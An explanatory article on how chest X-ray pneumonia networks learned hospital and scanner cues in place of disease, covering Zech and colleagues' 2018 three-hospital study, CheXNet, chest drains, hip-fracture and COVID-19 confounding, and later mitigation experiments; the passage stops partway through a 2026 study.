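# Pneumonia X-ray models that learned the hospital instead of the disease

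## How chest X-ray models were built and tested before 2018

In 2018 John Zech, of California Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, then tested them on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. A network trained on the combined images of two hospital systems did much worse at a third, apparently because it had learned to recognise where an image came from and used that as a clue to the disease. The case has become a standard example of a shortcut, a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. This section explains how researchers built and scored such networks in 2017, and what kind of mistake their tests could not catch.

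### Pneumonia on an X-ray

Pneumonia is an infection of the lung. X-rays pass easily through air, so a healthy lung looks dark, and areas where fluid has filled the air spaces look white. Zech used the word "finding" for a feature of the image that the disease itself causes in a 2018 essay for general readers, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* Patchy whiteness in the lung is a finding of pneumonia, but also of many other conditions. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), which presented the best-known pneumonia network of the period, described the appearance of pneumonia as often vague and easy to confuse with other conditions, and noted that radiologists vary considerably in when they diagnose it.

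Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) write in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a positive X-ray is "necessary but not sufficient" for a diagnosis, because the patient must also have symptoms and signs that fit. A network that receives only the image has no information about fever or cough, so at best it can estimate how likely a radiologist would be to call the image consistent with pneumonia.

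### From photographs to X-rays

The models are convolutional neural networks (CNNs) that learn from labelled X-rays to predict the probability of disease. A CNN passes the image through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters across the output of the previous layer. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger patterns. A final step converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The network learns its filters during training, which compares its output with the label on each image and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error.

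Researchers usually started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled everyday photographs, rather than with random weights. This first stage is called pretraining. They then replaced the network's last layer with one that outputs a probability of disease and continued training on X-rays, which is called fine-tuning. Pretraining saves time because the filters that detect edges and textures in photographs are also useful for X-rays.

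The borrowed networks took small pictures as input, so researchers shrank each X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels. That left 50,176 pixels, less than 1% of the roughly six million in an original of about 3000 × 2000. Zech and colleagues thought this was a real drawback. Shrinking discards detail that a radiologist would want, and a network without that detail may rely more heavily on clues unrelated to the disease.

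Nothing in this procedure specifies that pneumonia is in the lungs. The label is the only training signal, so the network can learn to use any feature of the image that helps predict the label, including one in the corner of the frame.

Before training, researchers divide the images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights, and the tune set, which many papers call the validation set, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They hold back the test set until the end and use it to compute the score reported in the paper. A typical split is 70%, 10% and 20%. Careful researchers split by patient rather than by image, so that the model isn't tested on patients whose X-rays were used in training.

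### Scoring a network

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects a rare disease. The prevalence of pneumonia, meaning the share of images labeled with it, was 1.2% in the main public dataset of the time. A program that answered "no pneumonia" every time would have been right on 98.8% of the images.

Researchers therefore usually report the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a network gives two diseased images the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy images the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a diseased image with a healthy one. The diseased image at 0.9 scores higher than all three healthy images, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than all but the healthy image at 0.6. Five of the six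 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair counts as half.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five by ten would not change it, although the network would then give a patient who has the disease a 4% chance of having it.

### What a test set from the same hospital cannot reveal

An internal test uses unseen images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, while an external test uses images from a hospital that supplied none of it. The difference matters because of confounders, which are factors, such as the scanner used, that are associated with both the image's appearance and the disease label.

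In a hypothetical hospital, the wards, where many patients have pneumonia, use one make of scanner, and the outpatient clinic, where few do, uses another. The ward scanner produces 80% of the images with pneumonia and 40% of the healthy images. The two makes leave slightly different borders around the picture. A model that ignores the lungs and reads only the border could score every ward image 1 and every clinic image 0. If each pneumonia image is paired with each healthy image, 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs combine a pneumonia image from the ward with a healthy image from the clinic, and the model orders these correctly. In another 44% of pairs, both images come from the same scanner and tie. Ties count half, so the AUC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

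Testing on a held-out fifth of this hospital's images does not reveal the problem. Those images come from the same two scanners in the same proportions, so the border predicts pneumonia equally well and the AUC is again 0.70. At a second hospital with only one make of scanner, every image gets the same score and the AUC falls to 0.5.

Learning the scanner border is a different failure from ordinary overfitting, which is much easier to spot. The network that Zech and colleagues used had 6,963,081 weights, enough to memorise quirks of individual training images. Those quirks do not recur in new images, even from the same hospital, so the error on the train set keeps falling while the error on the tune set stalls. The researcher sees the gap and stops training. The scanner border recurs in the train, tune and test sets, so no gap opens and the usual safeguards do not detect the problem.

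### ChestX-ray14

Large CNNs need large datasets, and the main one for chest X-rays came from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) first described it in *ChestX-ray8*, as 108,948 frontal X-rays labeled for eight conditions. They soon extended it to 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, labeled for fourteen conditions, and renamed it ChestX-ray14. Of these images, 1,353 were labeled "pneumonia".

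Wang and colleagues labeled 112,120 images by running software over the reports that radiologists had already written in the course of their work. Two programs searched each report for the names of diseases, and hand-written grammatical rules then removed mentions that were negated or uncertain. For example, the rules were meant to remove all three findings in "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion". To check the labels, two annotators read 900 reports. They found that 88.9% of the pneumonia labels were right, but on a smaller outside collection of reports only 44.4% were.

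Both checks compared the labels with the text of reports, not with the images. The radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner compared labels with the images in an audit that forms part of the thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021). Of the 50 images with the pneumonia label in the audit, 60% plausibly showed pneumonia by a lenient standard, and 50% did by a standard closer to clinical practice. The sample was small, and its only reader lacked the patient histories that may have justified some of the labels. The audit also found a more basic problem, which is that ChestX-ray14 treats pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration as separate labels, although a radiologist can rarely tell them apart on the image without clinical information.

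Testing can miss these errors in the same way it misses the scanner border. If the test labels come from the same software as the training labels, a network that learns to reproduce the software's mistakes is scored as correct. Researchers still use the dataset but have learned to work around the problem. Partly because of Oakden-Rayner's objections to ChestX-ray14, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats its main result on a second collection, in which a radiologist had outlined the disease on each image.

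### CheXNet

The first networks trained on the NIH images were not very good at detecting pneumonia. Wang and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.658 for it on ChestX-ray14. In November 2017, Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford raised this to 0.768 with CheXNet, a 121-layer DenseNet (a type of CNN) pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned as described above. Because pneumonia was so rare in the data, they made a mistake on a positive image count N/P times as heavily as the same mistake on a negative one, where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative training images. At a prevalence of 1.2%, this ratio is about eighty.

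With an AUC of 0.768, CheXNet still put nearly a quarter of pairs in the wrong order, but it became famous for a comparison with radiologists. Four Stanford radiologists, with between 4 and 28 years of experience, labelled 420 of the NIH images. The images had no confirmed diagnoses, so the team scored each reader, including CheXNet, against the others. They used F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a reader's positive calls that the reference reader also made) and recall (the share of the reference reader's positive calls that the reader also made). CheXNet averaged 0.435 against the four radiologists. The radiologists, each scored against the other three and CheXNet, averaged 0.387. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.005 to 0.084, barely excluded zero, and one radiologist scored higher than CheXNet, at 0.442.

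According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists?*, an earlier version of the paper instead used the radiologists' majority vote as the ground truth for the comparison and reported an AUC of 0.788 for CheXNet.

On images alone, CheXNet agreed with four radiologists slightly better than the radiologists agreed with one another and with CheXNet. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged that neither the model nor the radiologists had the patient's history or a side view of the chest, and that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view. In Stanford's public announcement, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*, Kubota (2017) made the stronger claim that the algorithm could diagnose pneumonia better than "expert radiologists working alone".

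All 420 test images came from the NIH, as did the 98,637 images used to train CheXNet, so this was an internal test for the network. The Stanford radiologists were reading another institution's X-rays, which made it, in a sense, an external test for them. How much this biased the comparison can't be determined from the study's design.

### The chest tube

In December 2017, within weeks of CheXNet, Oakden-Rayner published a blog post on problems in ChestX-ray14. Zech and colleagues later cited it for the concern that a network trained on such images might learn to detect chest drains instead of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In a pneumothorax, air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly insert a drain, which is a tube, to let it out. The drain is obvious on an X-ray, while the collapsed lung can be subtle. In the later audit, Oakden-Rayner found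 drains in 80% of the images labelled as pneumothorax. Often the lung no longer looked collapsed, presumably because the treatment had worked.

A sample image in the CheXNet paper shows a collapsed lung with a chest tube in place. According to the caption, the model detected the abnormal lung. The evidence is a saliency map, a heatmap meant to show which parts of an image drove a model's prediction. The heatmap is blurry and the tube is on the same side of the chest, so the map is weak evidence that the model detected the abnormal lung rather than the tube.

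In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used a copy of CheXNet built by Zech to test whether the model relied on chest drains to detect collapsed lung. Its overall AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87, but it scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one, which are untreated and can be fatal. Part of the gap may have come from the labels, which were less reliable for images without drains, so the gap does not quite prove that the model relied on the drain.

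Stronger evidence came later from Kina and Petersen (2026). In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, they built a training set in which 75% of the images with a collapsed lung showed a drain and 75% of the others did not. A standard network reached an AUC of 0.995 on test images that showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, or neither. On images that showed only one of the two, it scored 0.23, far worse than guessing. Adjusting the scores separately for images with and without drains brought both AUCs to 0.73. The network had therefore learned real signs of the disease too, but the drain had outweighed them in its scores. The adjustment works only if one knows which images show a drain.

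Chest tubes are in one respect a harder problem than scanner borders, because an external test exposes only clues that differ between hospitals. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with tubes almost everywhere, so a model that detects tubes instead of collapsed lungs might pass an external test and then miss a patient who arrives at an emergency department without one. Zech and colleagues noted that a model that exploits common medical practice may work well at other hospitals and still have little clinical use.

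A large 2017 study of networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina found AUCs between 0.889 and 0.983 at outside hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues knew of no similar study for X-rays or other radiological images. They began their July 2018 preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, by stating that nobody had yet shown that a network trained on one hospital's X-rays would work equally well at another.

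## The 2018 study of pneumonia models across three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three hospital systems. The NIH supplied the 112,120 images of ChestX-ray14, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York supplied 42,396, and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care supplied 3,807. The team trained pneumonia networks on the first two collections and kept all of Indiana's images for external testing. They did not fix an analysis plan in advance, and they added one of the most useful checks only after outside reviewers read the work.

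### Why Mount Sinai had so much pneumonia

Pneumonia prevalence was 1.2% at the NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% at Indiana. Zech and colleagues gave two reasons for the difference.

Mount Sinai's patients were sicker. Of its X-rays with a recorded scan type, 80% were portable, meaning a technician had wheeled the machine to the bed of someone too ill to travel to the radiology department. Indiana's images all came from outpatients. The NIH does not publish its mix of inpatients and outpatients, but Zech and colleagues thought it included many outpatients because its pneumonia rate was so close to Indiana's.

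The other reason is that Mount Sinai's labels followed a looser standard than those in the other two collections. The team counted a radiology report as positive whenever the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility. They labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a text program on them to label the rest. In a trial on 122 of the hand-labelled reports, described in the July preprint by Zech and colleagues, the program missed 7 of the 41 positive reports and wrongly flagged 7 of the 81 negative ones. But 34% of those 122 reports were positive by the hand labels, so if they were typical, the high rate was present in the human labels too.

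Because of the looser standard, "pneumonia" meant different things at different hospitals. An X-ray with a doubtful patch might count as positive at Mount Sinai and negative at the NIH. A network trained to predict the labels does so more accurately if it gives Mount Sinai's images higher scores. The study's data are not enough to determine how much of the difference came from the patients and how much from the labelling.

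### What the networks scored

Zech and colleagues trained three models with the same 121-layer design as CheXNet: one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images, and one on both (the pooled model). The table gives each model's AUC for pneumonia on each test set, with 95% confidence intervals for Indiana.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Combined NIH and Mount Sinai test | Indiana test |
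|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) |
| Both (pooled model) | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) |

The team compared internal and external results five times, and the external result was significantly worse in three. The NIH model did worse on Mount Sinai images than on NIH images, the Mount Sinai model did worse on NIH images than on its own hospital's, and the pooled model fell from 0.931 on its combined internal test to 0.815 at Indiana (P = 0.001). Neither single-site model did significantly worse at Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the comparisons could easily have missed a moderate drop.

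The difference in pneumonia prevalence between hospitals can explain only the pooled model's drop in performance. A network trained on X-rays from one hospital cannot learn that another has more pneumonia, so the two single-site drops must have some other cause, such as differences in labelling, patients or image processing, or a confounder inside the training hospital.

The strangest result in the table is that the pooled model scored 0.931 on the mixed test images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, far higher than its 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone or its 0.733 on the NIH's.

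### The arithmetic behind 0.931

Zech and colleagues suggested that the pooled model adjusted its predictions to the prevalence of pneumonia at each hospital. A check they added after review supports this. They scored every test image using only the pneumonia rate of the hospital it came from, and got an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. They do not derive that number. The calculations below are not in their paper, but use only its published figures.

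A ranking by hospital gives each image one of two scores. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proved that the AUC of any two-valued predictor, with ties counted as half, is the average of its sensitivity (the share of diseased images that get the higher score) and its specificity (the share of healthy images that get the lower one). Here the higher score goes to Mount Sinai. So

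AUC = (p + q) / 2,

where p is Mount Sinai's share of the diseased test images and q is the NIH's share of the healthy ones.

The combined test had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. The published rates and accuracy figures imply that about 3,000 of the Mount Sinai images and 265 of the NIH images were labeled as pneumonia. Mount Sinai therefore supplied p = 3,000 / 3,265 = 0.919 of the pneumonia images, and the NIH supplied q = 21,797 / 27,185 = 0.802 of the others. The average of p and q is 0.860, compared with the published 0.861. The Mount Sinai model, which did examine the images, scored 0.862 on the same test.

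The same counts show where the pooled model's AUC of 0.931 came from. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) examines whether risk scores, such as those used in bail decisions, rank people from different groups fairly. It shows that an overall AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs for each combination of the positive case's group and the negative case's group. With two hospitals as the groups, there are four combinations.

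| Diseased image from | Healthy image from | Share of all pairs | Pairs the pooled model ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.7% | at least about 98% (calculated) |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.2% | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.5% | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.6% | unknown |

Pairs from the same hospital contribute 0.182 × 0.805 + 0.065 × 0.733, or about 0.194, to the total, so pairs that cross hospitals must contribute the other 0.737. Even if the model ordered every pair in the bottom row correctly, that row would contribute only 0.016, and the top row would have to contribute 0.721 out of a possible 0.737, or 98%. If the model got the bottom row entirely wrong, as a model that ranks mainly by hospital would, it must have ordered almost every pair in the top row correctly.

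The same calculation gives 89% to 91% for the Mount Sinai model on the top row and 79% to 81% for the NIH model. Pooling the training data raised the combined AUC by 0.069 over the Mount Sinai model, but less than 0.002 of that came from better ordering within either hospital. Almost all of the gain came from distinguishing Mount Sinai's pneumonia cases from the NIH's healthy chests.

A network that orders only 73% to 80% of pairs correctly within a hospital is unlikely to reach 98% across hospitals by detecting pneumonia better. *Artificial Intelligence May Fall Short When Analyzing Data Across Multiple Health Systems*, Mount Sinai's press release for the study, said the networks had "cheated at their predictive task". That is a roughly fair description of the pooled model, although some of the cues it used may have been medical. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than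 the NIH's, and a network might detect age or general frailty from an X-ray as well as the make of the scanner.

The breakdown also changes how to read the fall to 0.815. Indiana's images all come from one hospital system, so its test contains no cross-hospital pairs. The fair comparison is therefore with the pooled model's scores within each training hospital, 0.805 and 0.733, and by that measure it lost nothing at Indiana. Its AUC there was also higher than those of the two single-site models (0.725 and 0.756), though the intervals are too wide to establish that pooling helped. So 0.931 was far too high an estimate of how the model would do elsewhere, but the main results don't show that learning the hospital made it worse at finding pneumonia in Indiana's patients.

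Chance in training adds some further uncertainty. The 2018 paper gives a single AUC for each model and test, apparently from a single training run. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, retrained a copy of CheXNet 50 times on the same NIH images, changing only their order. The AUC for pneumonia averaged 0.760 and, excluding the highest and lowest runs, varied by 0.023. Scores for individual patients were much less stable. One X-ray ranked anywhere from the 48th to the 95th percentile for pneumonia risk, depending on the run. Gaps such as 0.733 against 0.750 could be noise from training, but the jump from 0.862 to 0.931 is three times the 0.023 range.

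None of the models was close to clinical use. Zech and colleagues simulated screening by setting the cut-off low enough to catch about 95% of the pneumonia images in each test set. At that cut-off, the pooled model flagged 77% of the healthy images at Indiana, and only 1.3% of the images it flagged there were labelled as pneumonia.

### Changing the prevalence on purpose

The natural data don't establish whether the difference in prevalence caused the inflated score, because the two hospitals differ in many other ways. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 cases from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. They kept overall prevalence at 5%, equal for men and women, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. They trained a network on each cohort, then tested it on held-out images with the same split and on Indiana's images.

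The fourth column of the table, again calculated from the formula above, gives the AUC of a prediction based on the hospital alone.

| Cohort | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at the NIH | AUC from hospital alone (calculated) | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 (0.885–0.914) | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| Mount Sinai mild | 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 (0.839–0.882) | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
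| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 (0.707–0.772) | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| NIH mild | 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 (0.778–0.836) | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| NIH severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 (0.826–0.871) | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

In the balanced cohort, the hospital carried no information about the label, and the internal and external results were nearly equal (P = 0.88). In the other four cohorts, the internal AUC was significantly higher than both the internal AUC in the balanced cohort and the same network's AUC at Indiana.

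The two NIH-heavy cohorts give the strongest evidence that the networks used differences between the hospitals. In these cohorts, a network scores higher by ranking NIH images above Mount Sinai images. Sicker-looking patients at Mount Sinai could explain the original 0.931, but here they would have worked against the network, and the internal score still rose. The networks must have used something that distinguishes the hospitals, favoring whichever hospital's images raised the score when ranked higher.

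The models seem to have used the difference in prevalence between hospitals almost fully. A network that ranked every image from the high-prevalence hospital above every image from the other, and matched the main pooled model within each hospital, would have an AUC of about 0.90 on the severe Mount Sinai cohort and 0.87 on the severe NIH cohort. The measured values were 0.899 and 0.849. This also explains the lower scores on the NIH-heavy cohorts, because every model except the one trained only on NIH images was worse at separating diseased from healthy images when both came from the NIH.

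The results at Indiana are less secure. The AUC was highest for the balanced cohort and fell as the imbalance grew, in both directions, which is what one would expect if the networks had come to rely on the hospital at the expense of the lungs. However, the significance tests compare internal with external results. None compares one cohort's Indiana result with another's, so the paper does not establish that 0.641 is really lower than 0.732. The intervals overlap widely, and all five results rest on the same 39 pneumonia images. (Because the images are the same, a paired test could have been more sensitive than the overlap suggests.)

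This is also in some tension with the main experiment. In the full data, pneumonia was 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, which falls between the "mild" and "severe" imbalances, yet the pooled model still reached 0.815 at Indiana. That model had about eight times as many training images as the artificial cohorts, which may have made up for any harm from the imbalance.

### Recognising the hospital and the department

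The pooled model could exploit differences in prevalence only if it could detect which hospital system an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate CNN to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 images from NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%), and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

They then made saliency maps for this classifier. The last layers of the network divide the image into a 7 × 7 grid, and the team calculated how strongly each of the 49 regions indicated a given hospital. The corners were especially strong indicators. On individual images, the maps highlighted the metal token that a technician places beside the patient as a laterality marker, which differed in style between hospitals. The often repeated detail about metal tokens comes from these maps of the hospital classifier. The paper has no such map for the pooled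 pneumonia model.

The token was not the only clue. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions each identified the NIH with at least 95% probability, and no image had fewer than 21 such regions. Zech and colleagues concluded that the network did not need the token, and suggested that scanner settings, image processing or file compression might leave traces across the whole picture. That is plausible, but the regions are less independent than the count suggests, because each region's value also reflects pixels outside its own square. A region over the lung may therefore carry some information from a nearby marker. The team did not test the classifier on images with the tokens removed, which would have been a more direct check.

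X-rays can also differ between departments of the same hospital. Another CNN sorted Mount Sinai's portable X-rays by department and made no mistakes on 5,805 images from inpatient wards and 449 from the emergency department. The team learned why only afterwards, when they looked through the images themselves. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so air looked white, and those images also carried distinctive text.

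Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%, and Zech and colleagues warned that a model built for a single hospital could exploit such a difference. Here it would have gained very little, because more than nine in ten of the portable scans came from the wards. By the formula above, a model that identified the department perfectly but used no other information would have an AUC of only 0.51.

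### Heatmaps of a pneumonia model

Zech published saliency maps for a pneumonia model in the essay *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* In one example, the model gave a 5% probability of pneumonia, higher than for 97% of the images in the dataset. The suspicious area was in the lower right lung, but parts of it had negative values on the map, meaning they counted against pneumonia. The strongest positive values were along the bottom edge of the image. In a second example, a suspicious patch in the upper right lung had a large negative value, while the laterality markers and the word "PORTABLE" printed on the image had positive values.

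These maps come from a different model, so they are not direct evidence for the study's explanation. The essay uses the NIH's 1.2% baseline and discusses gaps in the NIH's records, so the network was apparently trained on NIH images alone, like the one in Zech's public code, *reproduce-chexnet* (Zech, 2018). Such a network cannot have learned to tell Mount Sinai from the NIH. It may have learned that patients who need a portable X-ray are more likely to have pneumonia, a clue that, like the chest tube, would probably still help in an external test. Zech could not measure how much this contributed, because the NIH's records do not show which X-rays were portable.

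## Later experiments on whether image models rely on the hospital, 2019 to 2026

In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained a separate network only to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was almost perfectly accurate. This showed that the hospital is readable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the image, but not that a pneumonia model uses it. A model uses the hospital if its prediction would change when the traces of the hospital changed and the patient's chest stayed the same. Readability is easy to confuse with use because it is much easier to measure.

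In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) ran 23,602 hip X-rays through a network trained only on everyday photographs. The network's features, the numbers it computes just before its final prediction, varied mainly by scanner. Because the network had not been trained on X-rays, it cannot have learned the scanner as a clue to disease. The features of almost any image model therefore probably contain information about the hospital, whether or not the model relies on it.

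### Hip fractures in matched patients

Badgeley and colleagues then used these features to predict whether the hip in each X-ray was broken, along with five patient traits, such as age or a recent fall, and 14 details of the hospital process, such as the scanner, the department and how urgently the doctor had ordered the image. All 20 predictions beat chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner's model and 0.78 for fracture.

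To find out what produced the 0.78, the team changed the test set but not the model. They kept the same 207 images with fractures and compared them with different sets of about 200 images without fractures.

| How the team chose the images without fractures | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all patient traits | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient traits and hospital processes | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) |

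If patients with and without fractures use the same scanners in the same proportions, detecting the scanner no longer helps a model predict fractures. Once the team had matched the patients on everything they could, the model did no better than guessing, so nearly all of its success had come from circumstances associated with fractures. Some of those circumstances concerned the patients rather than the hospital, since matching on traits such as body mass index, pain and falls lowered the model's score from 0.76 to 0.67.

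The team repeated the test on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built earlier, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. This test was weaker because fewer recorded variables were available for matching, but the result still suggests that reliance on confounders is not inevitable. Badgeley's model was a simple regression on features learned from photographs, and it may have relied on differences between scanners because it could not detect fractures well.

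A model that relies on patient traits can also lead a doctor to count the same evidence twice, because the doctor already knows traits such as the patient's age. Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture and one patient's age multiplies the odds by four, which gives a probability of about 11%. The score of a model that detects only age would reflect the same fourfold increase. A doctor who treats the score as independent evidence multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 33%.

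Badgeley and colleagues simulated this doctor with a formula that treats the image score and the patient's traits as independent. The formula reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together, which could account for the overlap between them. The difference is small, and no real doctors took part. But AUC depends only on how patients rank, so it would miss much of the harm from estimating a probability of 33% when it should have been 11%.

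### COVID-19 and the swapped markers

Matching requires patients with and without the disease from the same source, which many datasets lacked early in the pandemic. Researchers took COVID-19 images from one collection and images without COVID-19 from another, so a model could classify every image correctly just by recognising which collection it came from. Joseph Janizek called this arrangement "worst-case confounding" (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021).

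DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset, taking its 408 positive images from journal figures and websites and its negative images from ChestX-ray14. Networks trained on it did very well on an internal test but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. "Half" presumably refers to the part of the AUC above 0.5, since halving the whole AUC would leave a model no better than chance. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2021.

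A drop like this can have other causes. For example, journal figures probably show unusually clear cases, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included patients whose X-rays looked normal. The team therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, as it did when they used simpler models.

The most direct evidence came from editing the images. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the first image and rose about a million-fold for the second (changes of −5.63 and +13.85 in the log odds). As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Based on the published p-values, none of these swaps lowered the first image's odds as much, and only about four raised the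 second's as much. Since the lungs were unchanged, the model must have used the markers. However, these figures come from a single pair of images, so they do not show how much the markers mattered on average.

In another image, the team moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, and the model's odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold. Positioning is a more troubling clue than the markers because it also differed between the Spanish images with and without COVID-19, so a model that relied on it would pass an external test for the wrong reason.

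DeGrave and colleagues gave the patient's sex as another possible example. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model that detects sex will do better than chance at both. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because they had shown that networks can detect a patient's sex at a new hospital, but not that the COVID-19 models used it.

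### When a second hospital makes a model worse

DeGrave and Janizek advised in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that each hospital should contribute both positive and negative images. In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton, Zhang and colleagues studied four public chest X-ray collections that already met this condition but differed in prevalence. Pneumonia ranged from 1.3% of images in the NIH collection to 6.8% in MIMIC-CXR.

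In one study, researchers trained two networks for each of nine labels, one on a single collection and the other on that collection plus a second, then tested both networks on both collections. They divided the test images into four groups by collection and by whether the label was present, and reported accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second collection lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the added images came from one of the two hospitals in the test. In 2018, a model trained on pooled data had scored higher at Indiana than either single-hospital model, but that comparison used AUC, which can hide a group that a model consistently gets wrong.

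Compton and colleagues then looked for signs that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. They split the images into two groups according to whether a model that used only the hospital would classify them correctly. Trained on MIMIC-CXR and NIH images, such a model would call every MIMIC-CXR image pneumonia and every NIH image clear. It would be right about MIMIC-CXR images with pneumonia and NIH images without it, which make up the "shortcut group", and wrong about the rest, the "leftover group". Learning real signs of pneumonia should not make a network worse in either group, whereas learning the hospital should help in the shortcut group and hurt in the leftover group. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the shortcut group and fell in the leftover group. A general change in how readily the network calls an image positive would not easily explain this, because each group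 contains both positive and negative images.

Adding a collection almost always helped with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but it seldom helped with pneumonia and often made results much worse. The prevalence of both diseases differed greatly between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggested that the results differed because pneumonia is harder to detect. Its median worst-group accuracy was 0.16, compared with 0.36 for cardiomegaly. Recognising the hospital helps a network more when the disease is hard to detect, which fits the hip-fracture results. However, the hospitals may also have labelled pneumonia less consistently, and the study could not separate the two explanations.

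The same paper shows that being able to identify the hospital from a network's features is weak evidence that the network relies on it to detect disease. A simple classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the features of every disease network, including networks trained on images from only one hospital, for which distinguishing hospitals could not have helped in training. Covering the metal tokens would not hide the hospital, because other parts of the image also contain traces of it. From a square of 8 × 8 pixels at the centre of the image, about 0.1% of its area, a CNN could distinguish MIMIC-CXR and Stanford's CheXpert collection from the NIH and a Spanish collection with 99.6% accuracy. It identified the exact collection 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

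Because the shortcut depends on a difference in prevalence, Compton and colleagues discarded negative images from the hospital with less disease until prevalence was equal. This balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a second hospital's data had been harmful, but training on the balanced pair was better than training on a single hospital's data in only 33. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital's data had already helped, probably because it discarded data.

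Some of the improvement may have had little to do with the hospital. Discarding negative images raises the share of diseased images in the training set, so a network labels more images positive. When a network misses most of the diseased images in its worst group, labeling more images positive would by itself raise the score.

### Removing the hospital from a model's features

Another approach keeps all the images and tries to remove information about the hospital from the features. Bouaziz and Chebouba tested this in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* (April 2026). They first trained a network on NIH and CheXpert images, without disease labels, to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same X-ray. In a second version, they also trained a classifier to identify the hospital from the features, and adjusted the network to make that classifier fail. They then froze each network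 and trained only a final layer to detect pneumonia, using NIH labels.

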